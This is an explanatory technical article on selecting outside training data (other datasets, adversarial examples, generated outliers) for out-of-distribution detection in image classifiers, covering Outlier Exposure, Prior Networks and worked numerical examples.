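# Choosing out-of-distribution training data for uncertainty-aware classifiers: outside datasets, adversarial examples and generated samples

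## What does a classifier learn from examples outside its domain?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples of those classes, but in use it also receives pictures that belong to none of them. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits may receive a letter or a photograph of a dog. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with such inputs. In-domain data come from the distribution the classifier is built to handle and have labels from its known classes. OOD inputs, which some papers call "out-of-domain", come from any other distribution. If the classifier's output is uncertain on OOD inputs, the system using it can reject them or pass them to a person.

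One family of methods directly trains the network to have low confidence on inputs outside its domain. Developers add a second collection of inputs to the in-domain data, called the outside training set, which stands in for all other inputs, and penalise confident output on it. This set can contain real images from another dataset, the output of a generative model, or adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small perturbation chosen, usually by following a gradient, to alter the model's output.

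### Confidence far from the data

A neural classifier with K classes computes K real numbers for each input, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. They always sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these", and they depend only on the differences between logits. An input unlike any training image still produces K logits, and if one exceeds the others by a wide margin, the confidence is high.

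Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) split the expected loss into the gap between the network's class probabilities and the true ones, which training can reduce, and the irreducible randomness of the labels. Both parts are averages over training inputs, so the loss does not constrain the network's output on other inputs, where the class probabilities may be nearly even or sharply peaked.

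ReLU networks are a large class of networks that use the activation function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each logit changes linearly with α at its own rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit. For example, if the logits of two classes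 differ by 0.5α, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10.

The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical linear weights, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. A more serious limit is that the theorem needs unbounded inputs, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To test how much of the effect remains for images, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the MNIST network still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of them, and the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9%.

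The same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function networks. Their outputs depend on the distance to the training points, so the class probabilities become almost uniform far from all of those points. The overconfidence therefore comes from the ReLU architecture, and no choice of training data removes it at infinity. Training can still change the output inside the bounded box where images lie.

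The problem is milder with real photographs. Hein and colleagues' plain CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images. It still averaged 80% on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, although none of the network's ten classes is a digit.

### Measuring detection

A system that acts on an uncertainty score accepts inputs whose uncertainty is below a threshold, and these inputs form the accepted region. Raising the threshold enlarges this region, so the system rejects fewer in-domain inputs but accepts more OOD inputs. This tradeoff makes a single error rate hard to interpret without its threshold.

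AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-domain input. Suppose three in-domain images have uncertainties 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images have 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. An uninformative score gives 50%, and a value below 50% means OOD inputs tend to get lower uncertainty than in-domain ones.

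FPR95 measures performance at one demanding threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain inputs. A network can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95. For the plain CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD data, Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 85% and an FPR95 of 78%, which means that a system accepting 95% of legitimate photographs would also accept more than three quarters of the house numbers.

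Some papers use the name FPR95 for the reverse quantity. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-domain inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Lower is better under both definitions, but the numbers are not comparable.

### Two reasons to be uncertain

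A hastily written digit may be a 4 or a 9, and even an experienced reader would hesitate over it. This is data uncertainty, which arises when classes overlap or labels are noisy, even for familiar inputs. A photograph of a dog shown to a digit classifier raises distributional uncertainty, which later papers also call knowledge uncertainty, because the input is unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argue for separating the two because they call for different responses. More training digits will not make the ambiguous one legible. Developers can, however, use inputs with high distributional uncertainty to decide which new data to collect.

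Class probabilities alone cannot distinguish an input that is ambiguous between known classes from one that is unlike any of them. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of methods that try to separate these cases, gives the example of two overlapping classes and a prediction of 50% for each. The network can give this prediction both for an input in the overlap, where 50% is correct, and for an input far from both classes, where it has no grounds for any prediction.

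### The training objective

The methods that use an outside training set share one form of objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in-domain}}\big[\ell_{\text{in}}(x,y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outside}}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(x')\big]$$

The first term rewards correct classification of in-domain data. The second penalises confident output on the outside training set, which needs no labels. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The methods differ in the target output they use in the second term.

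The simplest target is a uniform distribution, in which every class gets probability 1/K. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed it under the name "confidence loss". They added to the classification loss a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the uniform distribution and the network's output on outside examples. Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the target for classifiers in their method, Outlier Exposure, which takes its outside examples from a large and varied auxiliary dataset. Their second term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the output:

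$$\ell_{\text{out}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log P(c \mid x')$$

With three classes, a confident output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on an outside example gives a loss of about 3.1, while a uniform output gives the minimum loss of 1.1. Gradient descent on this term moves the logits for an outside example closer together.

Hendrycks and colleagues usually fine-tune a trained classifier, for ten epochs in the image experiments. After trials on validation outliers kept separate from the test outliers, they set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, choosing values that left classification accuracy almost unchanged. At test time, the OOD score is the negative of the largest class probability. Hein and colleagues have the same target, but their second term is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal.

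The uniform target merges the two kinds of uncertainty, because the network learns to give unfamiliar inputs the same output it should give an in-domain input that is equally likely to belong to any class. How much this matters depends on the data. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With a hundred classes, the output for an image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a uniform output has an entropy of 4.6, so a threshold can separate them. With three classes that overlap heavily, the gap can disappear.

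### A flat Dirichlet as the target

Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by changing what the network outputs. Instead of one set of class probabilities, a Prior Network gives a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density at the probabilities $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$ is

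$$\text{Dir}(\pi; \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to real numbers. The concentration parameters $\alpha_c$ are positive numbers, one for each class, and their sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision. The mean probability of class c is $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$, and the distribution is more concentrated around its mean when the precision is larger.

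Bayes' rule updates a Dirichlet prior by adding one to a class's parameter each time that class is observed. Before any observations, every parameter can be set to 1. This is the flat Dirichlet, under which every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. With three classes, a hundred observations of the first class change the parameters from (1, 1, 1) to (101, 1, 1).

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) sets training targets for the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per class. Each parameter starts at 1, and for an in-domain image the right class gets an added value, for which the paper gives 100 as a suitable example. With three classes, an in-domain image of the first class gets the target (101, 1, 1), with a mean of 0.98 for the right class. An outside example gets (1, 1, 1), with a mean of 1/3 for each class.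 The target for an ambiguous image isn't set by hand but should arise from the labels. If half the training images of a certain appearance have the first label and half the second, the average of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) is (51, 51, 1). An image that could equally be any of the three classes should get about (34.3, 34.3, 34.3).

The next table compares these four cases. Its last column gives the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, which is the entropy of the Dirichlet's mean minus the average entropy of the class distributions drawn from it. It is high when those distributions differ widely from each other.

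| Input | Concentration parameters | Mean probabilities | Entropy of the mean | Precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear in-domain image | (101, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 103 | 0.008 |
| Torn between two classes | (51, 51, 1) | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.74 | 103 | 0.009 |
| Torn between all three | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 103 | 0.010 |
| Outside example | (1, 1, 1) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.265 |

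The entropy of the image that is ambiguous between two classes is closer to that of the outside example than to that of the clear image, and the image that is ambiguous between three classes can't be distinguished from the outside example by entropy. A threshold on entropy that rejected unfamiliar inputs would therefore also reject many ambiguous in-domain images. The precision, however, is 103 for every in-domain image and 3 for the outside example, and the mutual information is more than twenty-five times as high for the outside example as for any in-domain image.

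The network itself changes little. If the concentration parameters are the exponentials of the logits, the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax output, which let Malinin and Gales describe an ordinary classifier as a Dirichlet model with an undetermined precision. Adding the same number to every logit scales the precision without changing the class probabilities. The Prior Network objective favors particular precisions, whereas cross-entropy training does not.

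The distinction made a large difference in a noise experiment by Malinin and Gales, which used MNIST as the in-domain data and OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as the OOD data. With clean images, the entropy of a plain network's output gave an AUROC of 98.8%. They then added strong random noise to the inputs in both training and testing, which made the digits hard to tell apart. The AUROC from entropy fell to 58.4%, not far above chance. A Prior Network's AUROC stayed at 99.8% when they scored it by differential entropy, the entropy of the Dirichlet density, which is highest when that density is flat.

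The benefit nearly disappears on clean data. The Prior Network separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 98.2% using entropy and 98.5% using differential entropy, and Malinin and Gales attribute the small difference to CIFAR-10's distinct classes. For such data, the choice between the two targets probably matters less than the choice of outside training set.

### Why reverse KL divergence replaced forward

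The first Prior Networks did not reliably produce the Dirichlet parameters (51, 51, 1) that an ambiguous image should get, because of the direction of the KL divergence between the target Dirichlet and the network's Dirichlet. KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward version averages over the target and heavily penalizes the model for having almost no mass where the target has mass. The reverse version averages over the model, so it penalizes mass that the model puts where the target has little.

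For the images that carry the first label half the time and the second label the other half, the effective target under forward KL is a mixture of the two sharp Dirichlets, with one peak at each of two corners, as Malinin and Gales showed in 2019. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out. With the worked example's numbers, the best fit has concentration parameters of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its precision is about 0.7, lower than the flat target's 3. Parameters below 1 push the density towards the corners and edges. The mutual information is about 0.62, more than twice that of an outside example. Judged by precision and mutual information, a familiar but ambiguous image would look further out of distribution than an OOD one.

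With reverse KL, the effective target is instead the normalised geometric mean of the two Dirichlets, which is itself a Dirichlet with the averaged parameters (51, 51, 1). Malinin and Gales compared the two losses on artificial data with three overlapping classes. After forward training, mutual information was higher along the in-domain class boundaries than outside the domain, whereas after reverse training it was low in-domain and high outside. The problem with forward training would also explain why, in their noise experiment the year before, the Prior Network's mutual information gave an AUROC of 22.3%, far below chance, while differential entropy worked almost perfectly. A density concentrated at the corners has high mutual information but low differential entropy.

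Training with forward KL also made classification less accurate. On CIFAR-10, with no auxiliary loss, the error rate was 14.7% with forward KL and 7.5% with reverse KL, compared with 8.0% for a plain network. The difference was slight on MNIST, 0.6% against 0.5%, and grew with the complexity of the data. The 2018 Prior Network had reached 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with forward KL, but Malinin and Gales write that competitive accuracy under forward KL requires an auxiliary loss such as cross-entropy, which reverse KL does not need.

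### The distribution that nobody can sample

Whatever its target, the objective needs samples from the unknown distribution of OOD inputs. In the NIPS 2018 reviews of *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, one referee pointed out that all such methods assume somebody has specified the OOD samples, although what counts as OOD depends on the application. The referee noted that in speech recognition it can be a foreign language, a word outside the vocabulary or an unfamiliar background noise, and that detection performance varies a good deal with the choice. Another referee objected that the paper gave the two terms of the loss equal weight without justification.

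Malinin and Gales first proposed two sources of outside training examples. Developers can use a generative model to produce points on the boundary of the in-domain region, as Lee and colleagues did, or they can use a different real dataset. Later in 2018, Malinin and Gales added adversarial examples as a third source. They trained one Prior Network with CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred other classes, as the outside data. A second network also received adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images as outside examples. They reasoned that every real photograph lies within the set of natural images, while an adversarial perturbation tends to push an image outside that set, where no photograph dataset has examples. Hein and colleagues used smoothed random noise, reasoning that it almost never resembles an in-domain image. Some Dirichlet methods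 use no outside examples, and Ulmer and colleagues classify these as a separate group. They warn that the usual way of training gives a Dirichlet network no incentive to predict a flat distribution on unfamiliar inputs.

Each of these substitutes covers only part of what lies outside the domain. The second term in the loss constrains the classifier's output on the outside training set, but away from both training sets its behaviour is as unspecified as a plain classifier's. Any uncertainty there has to come from generalisation, which may or may not work. After Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a house-number classifier to ordinary web photographs as outliers, it gave low confidence to emojis and to letters on street signs. When they used images distorted with noise as the outliers instead, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than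 before.

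## How close to the in-domain data should the outside examples lie?

How closely the outside examples resemble the in-domain data affects which inputs the classifier accepts. If they are all very different from the in-domain data, a boundary almost anywhere in the gap between the two sets fits the training data. The accepted region then tends to be loose and admits OOD inputs that fall in the gap. If the outside examples touch or overlap the in-domain data, the boundary cuts into the in-domain data. The accepted region becomes tight, and the system rejects inputs that it should classify.

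A loose rule for what counts as "outside" shrinks the region that the classifier accepts as in-domain. For example, the developers of a cat-and-dog classifier might treat every photograph from another dataset as an outside example. If some of those photographs show cats, training on them lowers the classifier's confidence on cats. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes this problem in a detector that learns from generated outliers. Some of the outliers contain altered in-domain objects, which contaminate the OOD class unless the developers restore those regions and correct the annotations.

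### A one-dimensional example

The trade-off is easiest to see with inputs that are single numbers. Let the in-domain data follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the outside examples be an equal mixture of N(−m, 1) and N(m, 1), so that m sets their distance. The system accepts an input x where the in-domain density is higher than the outside density. The ratio of the two is

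$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = e^{-m^2/2}\cosh(mx), \qquad \cosh(t) = \frac{e^{t}+e^{-t}}{2}$$

Since cosh grows as its argument moves away from zero, the accepted region is an interval centred on zero. The next table gives this interval and both error rates for four distances. The OOD test inputs come from N(3, 1).

| Distance m | Accepted region | In-domain inputs rejected | OOD test inputs admitted |
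|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.09 to 1.09 | 27.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | −1.34 to 1.34 | 17.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | −2.17 to 2.17 | 3.0% | 20.4% |
| 6 | −3.12 to 3.12 | 0.2% | 54.6% |

At m = 1, the outside examples lie mostly among the in-domain data, and the system rejects more than a quarter of legitimate inputs. At m = 6, it rejects almost no legitimate inputs, but it accepts more than half of the test inputs, which now lie halfway between the in-domain data and the outside examples.

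### Resetting the threshold

These differences depend on the rule that the system accepts an input where the in-domain density is higher. Developers can choose another threshold, such as one that accepts 95% of held-out in-domain inputs. Choosing it requires no OOD data. In the example, the accepted region then runs from −1.96 to 1.96 for every value of m, and the system admits 14.9% of the test inputs in all four cases.

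The four cases agree because cosh(mx) increases with the size of x whatever the value of m. Moving the outside examples changes the scores but not the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC is 96.7% each time. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of in-domain and OOD distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95. Comparing outside training sets at a fixed threshold can therefore show a large difference that a new threshold would remove.

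In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems to settle the question in favour of nearby examples. They model the in-domain data as a Gaussian cluster at the origin, the OOD test inputs as a cluster centred at a point a, and the outside training examples as a cluster centred at a′. The best classifier for the training data divides the space halfway between the origin and a′. If a′ is at least as far from the origin as a, the error under small adversarial perturbations grows as a′ moves further out.

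If we leave out the perturbations and put both clusters in the same direction, we can compute the two errors from their formula. With the test inputs and the training examples both at distance 3, the classifier rejects 6.7% of in-domain inputs and admits 6.7% of OOD inputs. With the training examples at distance 6, the rates are 0.1% and 50%. The increase in admitted OOD inputs comes entirely from the halfway threshold, because the classifier's score depends only on the direction of a′ and so ranks inputs the same way at every training distance. The total of the two rates is lowest when the training examples are as far out as the test inputs. With the training examples at distance 2, the classifier rejects 15.9% and admits 2.3%, a total of 18.1%, compared with 13.4% at distance 3.

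Distance does affect the ranking when the outside examples lie farther away in one direction than in the other. If half of them come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(6, 1), the inputs −1 and 3 get the same score, even though in-domain inputs are 55 times as common near −1 as near 3. When the threshold is reset to accept 95% of in-domain inputs, the system accepts 58.6% of inputs from N(3, 1) but only 8.9% of inputs from N(−3, 1). No single threshold can correct both sides, because the accepted region extends too far in the positive direction and not far enough in the negative direction.

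Real networks also don't match the ideal density ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their results describe the best possible classifier, which training may approach extremely slowly. They show that the ideal classifier for separating in-domain data from uniform noise ranks inputs by their in-domain density alone. But they argue that a real network that separates photographs from noise can't be expected to have learned much about photographs of other classes. Noise differs from photographs in so many ways that a network can recognise it from crude features. This is probably the main reason distant outside examples work badly even after developers reset the threshold.

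### Covering every direction

If all the outside examples lie on one side, at N(m, 1) with m positive, the density ratio increases steadily with x and the system accepts every input below m/2. It accepts an input at −10, ten standard deviations from the in-domain mean, and gives it less uncertainty than practically any in-domain input. When the threshold is reset to accept 95% of in-domain inputs, the system accepts 8.8% of inputs from N(3, 1), which is better than with outside examples on both sides. But it accepts practically all inputs from N(−3, 1), with an AUROC of 1.7%. Moving the outside examples closer or further away on the same side doesn't change these results, so covering both sides is a separate requirement from choosing the right distance.

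Mirzaei and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of dimensions, assuming clusters so narrow that they are almost points. If the outside training examples form one cluster, the worst-case error is 50%, because the OOD inputs can lie on the opposite side of the in-domain data, where the classifier accepts them all. If the examples are spread evenly over a sphere around the in-domain data, at the same distance as the OOD inputs, the classifier's boundary is a smaller sphere inside it and the worst-case error is zero.

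Outside examples can be close to the in-domain data and still leave most of the space uncovered. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, illustrated this with "two moons", an artificial dataset of two crescents in a plane. They gave a small network a third class for outside examples. When those examples lay only along the decision boundary between the crescents, or in a compact group beside one of them, the network still assigned most of the plane to a known class. It assigned much less of the plane to a known class when the examples surrounded both crescents evenly. The decision boundary between known classes is therefore different from the outer edge of the in-domain data, although researchers call both a "boundary".

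Outside examples may not also need to fill the space further out. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee and colleagues compared outside examples from a square of side 100 with those from a square of side 40. They concluded that filling the whole space could require an almost infinite number of examples, and that examples near the in-domain data might be more effective. Their intuition was that the effect of a boundary around the in-domain region might spread outwards.

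Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that training on outside examples close to the in-domain data can leave a classifier overconfident farther away. Their in-domain data were two clusters in a plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, and they counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. They trained a ReLU network to give uniform class probabilities on outside examples close to the clusters, then tested it on points from a square of side 100. The network was highly confident on many points far from both clusters. The problem disappeared when the outside training examples came from the whole square, or when they stayed close to the clusters but the network had an explicit "reject" class for them.

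The difference follows from the linear growth of a ReLU network's logits far from the data. For the output to be uniform there, all the logits must rise at exactly the same rate as each other in every direction, and examples near the data do little to enforce this. A reject class has its own logit, which only needs to rise faster than the others. Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that training reliably finds such a solution, and their evidence comes from artificial data. They also acknowledge that Lee and colleagues got worse results with a reject class, and suggest that the generated examples may have covered the in-domain boundary poorly.

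### The thin shell

Surrounding the in-domain data with a thin layer of outside examples can combine closeness with coverage. Malinin and Gales did this in the 2019 experiment on artificial data that compared forward and reverse KL training. The three in-domain classes were overlapping Gaussian clusters with equally spaced centres and a standard deviation of 4, and the outside training examples formed a thin shell around all three. The in-domain and outside losses had equal weight. In this setting, the shell was enough for reverse KL training to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

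Malinin and Gales did not test the shell at other distances or report its false rejection and false acceptance rates, so their experiment supports the choice of loss more than any particular distance. Training on a shell also means the network must extrapolate to points far beyond it. With exponential outputs, a flat Dirichlet requires every logit to be zero, and a ReLU network whose logits change linearly with distance generally will not keep them at zero.

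A modest number of points can form a closed ring around data in a plane, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and no practical number of examples can surround a collection of such images in every direction. Generating the examples doesn't guarantee coverage even in a plane, where the generative network that Vernekar and colleagues trained left parts of the in-domain boundary uncovered. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that another way of generating boundary samples formed a closed boundary around the in-domain points.

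*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) moves the shell from the input space to the network's internal features, which have far fewer dimensions than the images. It creates artificial feature vectors between two limits on the Mahalanobis distance, both set as quantiles of that distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a class's centre relative to the spread of that class in each direction. Using quantiles makes the trade-off explicit. For example, a shell that begins at the 95% quantile leaves 5% of the in-domain features beyond its inner edge.

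### What the network learns where the two sets overlap

A Gaussian cluster has no sharp edge, so any shell near it contains some in-domain inputs. At such places the two terms of the loss demand different outputs for the same input. One can calculate the best compromise from the densities of the two training sets and the loss weight λ. The in-domain share of the total training weight at x is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

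With uniform targets, both terms of the loss are cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so a weighted sum of two cross-entropies has the same minimum as a single cross-entropy whose target is the weighted average. The output that minimises a cross-entropy equals its target. The ideal classifier's output is therefore

$$P(c \mid x) = w(x)\, P_{\text{in}}(c \mid x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

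where $P_{\text{in}}(c \mid x)$ is the true probability of class c for an in-domain input at x. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this result and derive from it what the confidence of such a classifier measures. Confidence depends on the product of w(x) and the amount by which the largest in-domain class probability exceeds 1/K. With three classes, an undoubtedly in-domain image that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes gets a confidence of 50%. So does an image with a clear class at a place where the outside set has three times the weight of the in-domain data. A threshold that rejects one of these images also rejects the other.

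A Prior Network with the reverse KL loss averages the concentration parameters instead. The averaging is the same as the one that gives an ambiguous in-domain image the target (51, 51, 1), but here it takes place between an in-domain target and the flat target:

$$\alpha(x) = w(x)\, \alpha_{\text{in}}(x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\,(1, \dots, 1)$$

The next table shows the results of both formulas for a three-class problem in which every in-domain input at x belongs to the first class. The loss weight is 1, so the first column is the ratio of the densities.

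| In-domain to outside ratio | First-class probability, uniform target | Concentration parameters, reverse KL | First-class probability, reverse KL | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in-domain | 1.00 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| 1:1 | 0.67 | (51, 1, 1) | 0.96 | 0.016 |
| 1:9 | 0.40 | (11, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.065 |
| 1:99 | 0.34 | (2, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.206 |
| Only outside | 0.33 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.265 |

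As the share of outside examples rises, a Prior Network stays confident much longer than a classifier trained with uniform targets. Where outside examples outnumber in-domain ones by nine to one, the ordinary classifier gives the first class only 40%, while the Prior Network still gives it 85%, and its mutual information is only a quarter of the value for a flat Dirichlet. The in-domain target adds 100 to one parameter, so even a small in-domain share contributes a lot to the average. If developers use the same outside training set and confidence threshold for both models, the Prior Network will accept inputs from a larger region. For inputs with one clear class, though, all the scores in the table rank them in the same order, so resetting the threshold removes this difference too.

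### The loss weight

The weight λ multiplies the outside density in the formula for w(x), so doubling λ has the same effect on the ideal output as doubling the number of outside examples everywhere. Where the two densities are equal, raising λ from 1 to 10 changes the Prior Network's target from (51, 1, 1) to about (10.1, 1, 1).

In the one-dimensional example with m = 2, the system accepts inputs where w(x) is above one half. Lowering the weight on the outside examples from 1 to 0.1 reduces false rejections from 17.9% to 1.2% but raises the share of OOD inputs accepted from 4.9% to 30.8%. At a weight of 5, the system rejects 64% of in-domain inputs. Above about 7.4 it rejects everything, because the weighted outside density is then higher than the in-domain density even at zero. Adjusting the weight can therefore compensate for outside examples that are too close or too far away, but it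 doesn't change the ranking of inputs, and in this example neither does the distance.

Malinin and Gales varied the weight considerably between outside training sets. They used 1 for the thin shell, 10 for a reverse-KL Prior Network with house numbers as in-domain data and CIFAR-10 as outside data, and 30 when the outside examples were adversarially altered in-domain images. They note that images altered only very slightly lie so close to the originals that their effective target is a mixture of the in-domain and outside targets, controlled by the weight.

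In real networks, the weight on the outside loss also affects classification and the ranking itself. *GOOD* (2025), which generates outlier images with a diffusion model, reports that a higher weight improves OOD detection but gradually lowers in-domain accuracy. At the chosen weight of 2.5, the AUROC was 96.28%, compared with 89.46% for the plain classifier, and the accuracy was 87.16%, compared with 87.64%. *Dream the Impossible* (2023), which also trains on diffusion-generated outliers, reports that detection was best at a weight of 1 and got worse when the weight was too high. The ideal formula predicts no such decline, which suggests that a strong outside loss interferes with the features the network needs for both tasks.

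### Experiments that vary the distance

To vary the distance of outside images, researchers need a way to measure it, and differences in pixel values are a poor guide to what an image shows. *BOOD* (2025) counts the adversarial steps needed to push an in-domain feature vector across the decision boundary, and generates its outliers starting from the vectors that need the fewest. *POEM* (2022) favors outliers to which a classifier separating in-domain from outside data assigns nearly equal probabilities of being either, and argues from a Gaussian model that training with such outliers requires fewer examples. Both measures depend on a trained model, so the nearest examples can change as the model changes.

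*Dream the Impossible* provides the most direct test of distance, using a hundred classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as in-domain data. A variance parameter controls how far the generated images depart from these classes, and the paper tested six values from 0.02 to 0.2. As the variance increased, images based on jellyfish and ladybirds gradually stopped resembling them. Moderate values produced useful outliers, but those produced at 0.2 were distant and did not help the network learn a compact boundary.

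*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method that generates outliers step by step in feature space and discards candidates closer to the in-domain data than a minimum margin. When the margin was too small, the method produced false outliers with a high in-domain probability, which gave the network misleading training signals. When the margin was too large, the method discarded more candidates, and the remaining outliers were less diverse and less representative.

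Mirzaei and colleagues took two existing detectors trained with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as the outside data and replaced those photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both detectors became worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under adversarial attack. In another experiment, they treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the in-domain data and the other nine as OOD. With adversarial training and unaltered test images, the average AUROC was 64.4% when the outside set was noise and 87.3% when it was ImageNet photographs.

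In the same experiment, using outside examples closer to the in-domain data than ordinary photographs did not help. Blends of ImageNet photographs with in-domain images scored slightly better than the photographs alone on Mirzaei and colleagues' combined measure of closeness and diversity, but the AUROC fell to 59.4%. With images from a generator whose training on the in-domain class was stopped early, the AUROC was 29.5%. This is well below chance, so the detector tended to give real in-domain images more uncertainty than OOD ones. These outside examples probably contained too much of the in-domain class, but the sources also differ in variety and visual artefacts, so the effect of distance is hard to isolate.

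AUROC also doesn't show which of the two errors changed. The 2026 street-scene study measured in-domain and OOD performance separately, but it varied only the number of outliers and did not vary their distance from the in-domain data. It kept the total at 10,702 images and changed the fraction that contained synthetic outliers. A quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement in OOD detection with almost no loss of in-domain accuracy. As the fraction increased further, in-domain accuracy fell steadily, by up to two percentage points.

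## Which real dataset can stand in for everything outside?

Real images are the easiest outside examples to obtain because they need no generative model, but choosing which ones to use is harder than collecting them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the collection as scraping, curating or downloading data unlike the training data.

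### From a dataset to a training batch

Developers first remove images from the outside dataset that belong to one of the classifier's known classes. They then give the remaining images the same size and pixel scaling as the in-domain images, because the network could otherwise separate the two sets by their format. For each gradient step, they draw images from both sets and use the weighted sum of the two losses.

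The outside set can be far larger than the in-domain set without making training much longer. In their Outlier Exposure experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues defined an epoch as one pass through the in-domain data, so most of a large outside set went unused. For a classifier of scene photographs, they drew 512 outside images at each step and fine-tuned for five epochs.

In 2018, Abbasi and colleagues used a simpler method, giving the classifier an extra "dustbin" class for outside images. For CIFAR-10, they added 15,000 outside photographs to the 50,000 in-domain ones. This classifier needs no threshold because it rejects an input whenever the dustbin class gets the highest probability.

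### CIFAR-100 as the outside of CIFAR-10

Malinin and Gales trained their 2018 Prior Network on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outside training set. They tested it on held-out CIFAR-100 images and on three datasets not used in training: SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| OOD test set | Plain network, entropy | Prior Network, differential entropy |
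|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, held-out images | 87.2 | 95.8 |
| SVHN | 90.8 | 98.5 |
| LSUN | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.7 | 94.6 |

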